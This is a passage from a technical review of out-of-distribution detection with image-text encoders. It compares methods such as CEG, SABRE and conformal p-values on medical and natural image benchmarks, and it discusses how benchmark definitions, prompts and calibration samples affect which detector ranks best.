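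The detectors that recognise children's X-rays almost perfectly are little better than guessing at recognising another disease. A test that mixed the two changes could give Mahalanobis an AUROC of about 80% and hide that it misses most unfamiliar diseases. Results also depend on the prompts. With the same encoder and images, using eight prompts instead of two raises layer selection's score on the children's X-rays from 20.2% to 88.3% for UniMedCLIP and from 16.2% to 80.2% for BiomedCLIP.

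It is unclear whether a high score on the children's X-rays is good. By the definition in the first section, the detector should accept an X-ray of a child with pneumonia because it belongs to a named class. Ju and colleagues count such images as outliers, as do Islam and colleagues. Ju and colleagues call their test "full-spectrum", but the full-spectrum tests in the survey by Miyai and colleagues count such images as ID. The same behaviour could therefore put a detector first in one full-spectrum test and last in another. Ju and colleagues also define some categories loosely. They treat colon tissue as a changed version of lung tissue because the labels "benign" and "adenocarcinoma" fit both, but a user who had named lung tissue would call colon tissue a different class.

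The brain scans in the CLASP study again combine the two changes. The ID images are healthy brains from OASIS, and the outliers are brains with tumours from another collection. CLASP scores at least 99.97% with both encoders, but it may be detecting the change of collection rather than the tumour. Layer selection, which was nearly perfect against CT scans in the tests by Rai and colleagues, scores 15.2% here with UniMedCLIP and 14.1% with BiomedCLIP. The comparison calls for caution because all the FPR95 values for the competing methods are multiples of 2.5, which would be surprising with the 181 ID scans and 1,125 outliers that the paper lists. Those methods may have been run on a much smaller sample.

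In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) study complete slides instead of small patches, using more than 14,700 slides from five research consortia. Their encoders, TITAN and CONCH, were trained on pathology images and text. Their detector, ZIO, represents each class by the average of two vectors, one from the class name and one from a single example slide, and scores a new slide by its highest cosine similarity to any class. With CONCH, which encodes patches separately, ZIO first selects the ten patches of the example slide that best match the class name, because most of a slide may show ordinary tissue. A misleading class name would therefore affect both the text vector and the choice of patches.

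Kahya and colleagues report that ZIO consistently beats the name alone, the example slide alone and 40 other detectors. Those 40 detectors may have been at a disadvantage because they ran on a ResNet-18, a network designed for images, which the researchers trained on lists of numbers from the pathology encoders. One set of slides has a different stain, so researchers can study a change of stain. But when an unfamiliar disease comes from a different consortium, its slides may also differ in scanner and preparation.

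A medical encoder is still worth having, because a detector is of little use in a system that cannot tell the named diseases apart. It can also represent the class names well enough for scores such as MCM to work on some tissues. But it does not settle which detector to use, because the ranking can change from one medical encoder to another. On MIDOG's near outliers, CLASP scores 7 points higher than plain Mahalanobis with UniMedCLIP but 2 points lower with BiomedCLIP. With any encoder, the user also has to decide whether a pneumonia X-ray from a children's ward should pass before a test can show which detector is better.

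## Two repairs: combining signals and measuring reliability on site

Users can't rely on a benchmark ranking or a better encoder to show which detector to trust in a new domain. The two central preprints each propose a way to depend less on that choice. De la Jara and colleagues combine several signals and reject an image if any one of them is unusually low. Wisell and Sekeh test every detector on labelled images from the deployment domain and ignore any detector that does no better than guessing. The first repair needs only ID images, while the second also needs examples of outliers.

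### The lowest of three percentiles

The Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG) wraps an existing detector, called the base, and computes two more signals, level and sharpness, from the same encoder pass. Level combines the image's best cosine with the best cosines of ten patches of it. Sharpness combines how far the best cosine exceeds the average with how far the strongest region stands out from the rest of the image.

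The three signals have different scales, so CEG replaces each value with its percentile among 1,000 unlabelled ID images. A percentile of 0.04 means that only 4% of those images have a value as low. The final score is the lowest of the three percentiles:

$$G(x)=\min\{U_{\text{base}}(x),\;U_{\text{level}}(x),\;U_{\text{sharpness}}(x)\}.$$

Suppose an image has percentiles of 0.60 for the base, 0.04 for level and 0.70 for sharpness. Its lowest percentile is 0.04 and its average is 0.447. CEG rejects the image if the lowest percentile is below a threshold, which is set so that 95% of a second set of ID images pass. The threshold is 0.05 if the same ID images are low on all three signals, and about 0.017 if different images are low on each. At a threshold of 0.045, CEG rejects the image. A rule based on the average would accept it, because its threshold would be 0.05 if the signals move together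 and about 0.22 if they are independent.

*Combine and Conquer* (2024), a study of ways to merge detectors, traces the practice of taking the minimum to a statistical test that Tippett published in 1931. CEG's contribution is its choice of signals.

### What the guard gains

On five tasks with CLIP ViT-B/16 (two versions of ImageNet, two of CIFAR, and MNIST), CEG lowers MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. The average weights ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST equally. The gap between the best and worst of the five class-name detectors shrinks from 29.9 points to 3.3.

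This convergence arises partly because all five guarded detectors share two of their three signals, so their scores would become more alike even if the shared signals were poor. The drop in the five detectors' average error, from 49.9% to 30.6%, is better evidence that combining signals helps.

Taking the minimum of the scores also rejects more images at any given threshold, whatever the added signals measure. To test whether this explains the gain, De la Jara and colleagues kept MCM as the base score and replaced level and sharpness with other quantities.

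| Signals added to MCM | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None | 42.6 |
| Random noise | 54.1 |
| Entropy of the class scores | 47.2 |
| Variance of the class scores | 47.2 |
| Sharpness | 37.5 |
| Level | 32.0 |
| Level and sharpness | 30.5 |

Adding an independent noise signal does harm because it gives some ID images a low minimum by chance. The threshold must then drop from 0.05 to about 0.025 to keep accepting 95% of ID images, so MCM's score rejects fewer outliers. A new signal has to catch enough outliers to make up for this loss, and the level signal clearly does.

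Level provides most of the gain, as we would expect, since the base doesn't use it. When the researchers added only the plain best cosine, FPR95 fell to 35.8%, so the patches account for much of the remaining improvement.

The evidence for using the minimum is weaker. The average of the three percentiles, which accepts the image in the example, reaches 32.6% with MCM, only about two points worse than the minimum. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the percentiles, reaches 30.0%, slightly better than the minimum. It treats an image with 0.10 on all three signals as stranger than the image in the example, while the minimum does the opposite. De la Jara and colleagues keep the minimum on principle, because they want any single signal to be able to reject an image, but their results don't require that choice.

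### Where the guard does harm

De la Jara and colleagues developed CEG on smaller samples of the same five tasks, so its results on those tasks cannot show that it works on new tasks. They then kept its settings unchanged and tested it with other encoders. CEG lowered performance in 55 of the 135 combinations of three base detectors, nine sets of pretrained weights and five tasks, once by 16 points. Performance fell in 11 of the 45 combinations with CLIP models, compared with 44 of the 90 with SigLIP2 and PE-Core.

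The table gives each detector's average FPR95, alone and with CEG, over thirteen units, including birds, satellite tiles and drawings.

| Base | CLIP alone | CLIP with CEG | SigLIP2 alone | SigLIP2 with CEG | PE-Core alone | PE-Core with CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.2 | 35.0 | 59.8 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 31.5 |
| MaxLogit | 41.3 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.4 | 27.1 | 28.2 |
| Energy | 63.3 | 32.7 | 56.4 | 34.8 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
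| MCM | 48.2 | 34.9 | 47.4 | 38.8 | 36.1 | 29.5 |
| GL-MCM | 44.8 | 33.5 | 48.5 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 30.4 |

With CLIP, every guarded detector beats every unguarded one. With the two newer encoders, unguarded MaxLogit beats all five guarded detectors. CEG still helps users there who would otherwise have picked MCM or Energy, but switching to MaxLogit would have helped them more on average.

On the satellite tiles, CEG helps MCM but hurts Energy. With CLIP, it raises MCM's AUROC on EuroSAT from 20.2% to 67.3%, because many of the photographs that MCM scored as familiar have a low level compared with satellite tiles. This removes the inversion, though MaxLogit alone does slightly better, at 69.3%. Energy already separated the tiles well, and CEG raises its FPR95 from 16.8% to 24.1%.

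The likely reason is that sharpness tends to be lower for these tiles than for the photographs, so it rarely rejects the photographs. The tiles with the lowest sharpness get low minimum scores, and the threshold has to be lowered to accept them. Energy then rejects fewer photographs, as it would if sharpness were replaced with noise.

De la Jara and colleagues also tested a milder version, CEG-P, which adds two thirds of the base percentile to one third of the minimum. The image in the example would score 0.413. CEG-P made only 14 of the 135 cases worse, none by more than about one point. However, they chose the two-to-one ratio after seeing where CEG had failed, and they present these results as development evidence. CEG-P is also too mild to repair a serious failure. On EuroSAT, it raises MCM's AUROC only to 33.3%, which is still an inversion, and leaves FPR95 at 99.5%.

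CEG cannot detect an inversion. An outlier that looks more familiar than most ID images gets a high percentile, and if this happens on all three signals, the minimum is also high. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) instead fits a probability distribution, a mixture of Gaussians, to several detectors' scores on ID images. This distribution can assign a low probability to unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones, but it would still miss outliers whose scores lie in the normal range.

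De la Jara and colleagues did not test CEG on medical images. On the colorectal patches, where MCM is inverted and the templates fit every image, level might not help the way it does on EuroSAT.

### Weights from a labelled sample

SABRE, the method of Wisell and Sekeh, does measure whether a detector points the wrong way. It uses a calibration sample, by default 75 ID images and 75 outliers from the deployment domain, all labelled and kept apart from the test. Each detector's AUROC on this sample, $A$, becomes a weight:

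$$w=\max(0,\;2A-1).$$

The weight is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On the colorectal tissue benchmark, Mahalanobis has an AUROC of 0.796, which would give it a weight of 0.592, while MCM has an AUROC of 0.312 and would get 0. The actual run used weights calculated from the smaller calibration sample, which were 0.48 for Mahalanobis and 0 for MCM.

SABRE combines the detectors by converting each score to the share of ID calibration images that score as less strange, then taking a weighted average of these shares. If a new image scores as stranger than 96% of ID calibration images under Mahalanobis but only 10% under MCM, an equal average is 0.53, which suggests an ordinary image. SABRE's weighted average is 0.96.

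Three language-model agents run the process. The Selector, based on Llama 3.1 8B, chooses which of nine detectors to run next on each image, up to three in total. The Reporter summarises the results so far, and the Analyst supplies the weights. Both use the smaller Phi-3.5.

Wisell and Sekeh ran controls on NCT-CRC with ViT-B/16 that separate the agents from the weights.

| Method | Detectors run per image | AUROC |
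|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 1.0 | 79.9 |
| All nine, measured weights | 9.0 | 78.7 |
| Random choice, measured weights | 2.3 | 76.6 |
| SABRE | 2.6 | 76.3 |
| All nine, equal weights | 9.0 | 68.6 |

Choosing detectors at random works as well as letting the Selector choose them if the weights are the same. The gain therefore comes from measuring the detectors, as Wisell and Sekeh acknowledge. Computing the weights takes one line of arithmetic and doesn't require a language model.

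Without the weights, the Selector and Reporter together reached 51.8%, well below the equal average of all nine detectors. More than half of their choices were MSP or MCM, whose scores are inverted on this tissue. With the weights, MSP and MCM still made up about 43% of the choices, but their scores had no effect on the result.

SABRE runs fewer detectors per image, but this may not save any time. Most of the detectors are short calculations on image vectors that the system has already stored, but each choice between them requires a call to a model with eight billion parameters. Wisell and Sekeh count detector calls rather than time, so their budget leaves out the calls to this model, which probably take longer than the detectors.

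### Why not pick the best detector?

A user who has the calibration sample could choose the detector with the highest AUROC on it. In the NCT-CRC run, Mahalanobis and SMAP tied for the highest weight. They score 79.6% and 78.1% in the main benchmark, compared with SABRE's 76.3% in the controls. The comparison is approximate because the benchmark uses different images from the same dataset. A user with labelled outliers can come close to identifying the best single detector, although Wisell and Sekeh say a deployed system cannot identify it in advance. They do not report this simpler selection rule as a control.

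Combining detectors has some merit. A weighted average protects a user who might pick the wrong detector from a small sample, and the 79.9% figure is slightly inflated because it belongs to the detector that did best on the test itself. On CRC-VAL, the tissue from other patients, SABRE reaches 81.9% with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, compared with 80.4% for the best single detector. With ViT-B/16, however, SABRE reaches 64.4% on CRC-VAL, compared with 69.6% for the best single detector, and does no better than guessing on the stomach tissue.

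The calibration outliers also came from the same three tissues (debris, lymphocytes and mucus) that the system later had to reject. A detector given a high weight for detecting mucus might fail on a tissue that nobody had labelled. Wisell and Sekeh report no test that used different outlier tissues for calibration and testing, so SABRE's results apply only to types of outlier that the user has already seen.

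### What ID images alone can show

ID images are enough to control false alarms. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study a way to turn any detector's score into a p-value. In its usual form, the user counts the ID reference images that look at least as strange as the new image, adds one, and divides by the number of reference images plus one. If 39 of 999 look at least as strange, the p-value is 0.04. Rejecting every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less rejects at most 5% of ID images on average, provided that new ID images come from the same source as the reference set.

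The guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds for any detector, including an inverted one. MCM would meet it on colorectal tissue and still accept most of the debris, lymphocytes and mucus. A correct false-alarm rate is therefore no evidence that a detector catches outliers.

Several detectors can share one such guarantee. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a rule that computes a p-value for each detector and sets stricter limits as detectors are added. With three detectors, a false-alarm rate of 5% and the usual correction for scores that depend on one another, if only one p-value is low, it must be about 0.009 or lower for the rule to reject the image. The image with p-values of 0.60, 0.04 and 0.70 would therefore pass. De la Jara and colleagues claim no such guarantee for CEG.

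The reference images also have to be free of outliers. As *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains, hidden outliers usually make the test too cautious. Suppose 50 of 1,000 supposed ID images are outliers and have the 50 strangest scores. A threshold that rejects 5% of the sample then rejects only those 50, and any new outlier with a slightly less strange score passes as ID. CEG has the same weakness because it takes its percentiles from unlabelled images that the user assumes to be ID.

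No check on ID images can establish that a score points the right way for every possible outlier. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which outliers matter. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) similarly shows that guarantees for learning a detector depend on conditions on the data. These theorems mean that a user has to supply some knowledge of the likely outliers, not that detection fails in practice.

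When labelled outliers are unavailable, researchers can compare detectors on artificial ones. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) starts from a small set of normal images, alters some of them, and ranks detectors by how well they separate the altered images from the rest. It alters images either by mixing their styles or by changing a small area with a technique called CutPaste. How well this works depends on how closely the artificial outliers resemble the real ones, since a detector that recognises a pasted patch may still miss a whole tissue type.

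A user with labels for the ID images can run a test closer to the real task by removing one class name from the list, treating the images of that class as outliers, and repeating this for every class. For colorectal tissue, one round would remove tumour from the list and check whether each detector rejects tumour patches. The test could reveal an inversion without any outside images, although a detector that passes may still fail on a tissue outside the original list. The user could also train a classifier on the labelled images, like the one COOkeD adds to CLIP.

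### What a few labelled outliers add

With labelled outliers, a user can compute each detector's AUROC and see whether its scores are reversed. The precision depends on the sample size. If 25 ID images and 25 outliers are independent, the measured AUROC of a detector that performs at chance has a standard deviation of about 8 points. With 75 of each, it is nearly 5.

A sample of 50 images would therefore usually show that MCM does worse than guessing on NCT-CRC, where its AUROC is 31.2%. Energy, at 43.6%, would appear better than guessing about one time in five. Mahalanobis and SMAP differ by only 1.5 points, so such a sample could not show which is better, but the choice between them matters little. SABRE's AUROC was 78.1% with 50 calibration images and 72.0% with 200, which suggests noise of this size.

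Finding the outliers may take the most effort. If 2% of incoming images are outliers, an expert has to look at about 1,250 randomly chosen images to find 25. Checking only rejected images would take less work, but an inverted detector accepts most of the outliers, so the expert has to label some accepted images too.

Experts can also keep labelling while the system runs. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) note in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* that thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images can let through 60% to 96% of outliers on the OpenOOD benchmark. Their method uses expert labels to adjust the threshold so that the share of accepted outliers stays below a chosen limit. With an inverted detector, however, a threshold could meet a strict limit only by rejecting nearly all ID images too.

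*ASAT* (2025) updates the score as well as the threshold, which could in principle correct a score that ranks images in the wrong order. Its guarantee assumes that the experts' labels are right and that the mix of images doesn't change. The guarantee covers new classes but not changes in noise or resolution, so a hospital that replaced its scanner would have to recheck the detector.

### With neither

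Without in-distribution images, a user can't compute percentiles, fit a Mahalanobis detector or set a threshold for the new domain. The user can still check whether any class names also describe likely outliers, as "Herbaceous Vegetation" describes many photographs of plants, and look for published results on similar images with the same encoder and version of the score.

*MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for similar cases. It turns short written descriptions of datasets and detectors into vectors and learns from past results to predict how well each detector will do on a new dataset, then picks the one with the highest predicted performance. In tests with 11 detectors and 24 pairs of datasets, its choices ranked better on average than those of 11 other selection methods.

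The method needs no labels from the new dataset, but it assumes that detectors that did well on similar datasets will do well again. The audit's two sets of drawings are a hard case for that assumption. Quickdraw and the DomainNet sketches could both be briefly described as hand-drawn pictures of everyday objects, yet Energy works well on Quickdraw and fails on the DomainNet sketches. A description would have to include whatever makes the two sets so different, which the audit does not identify.
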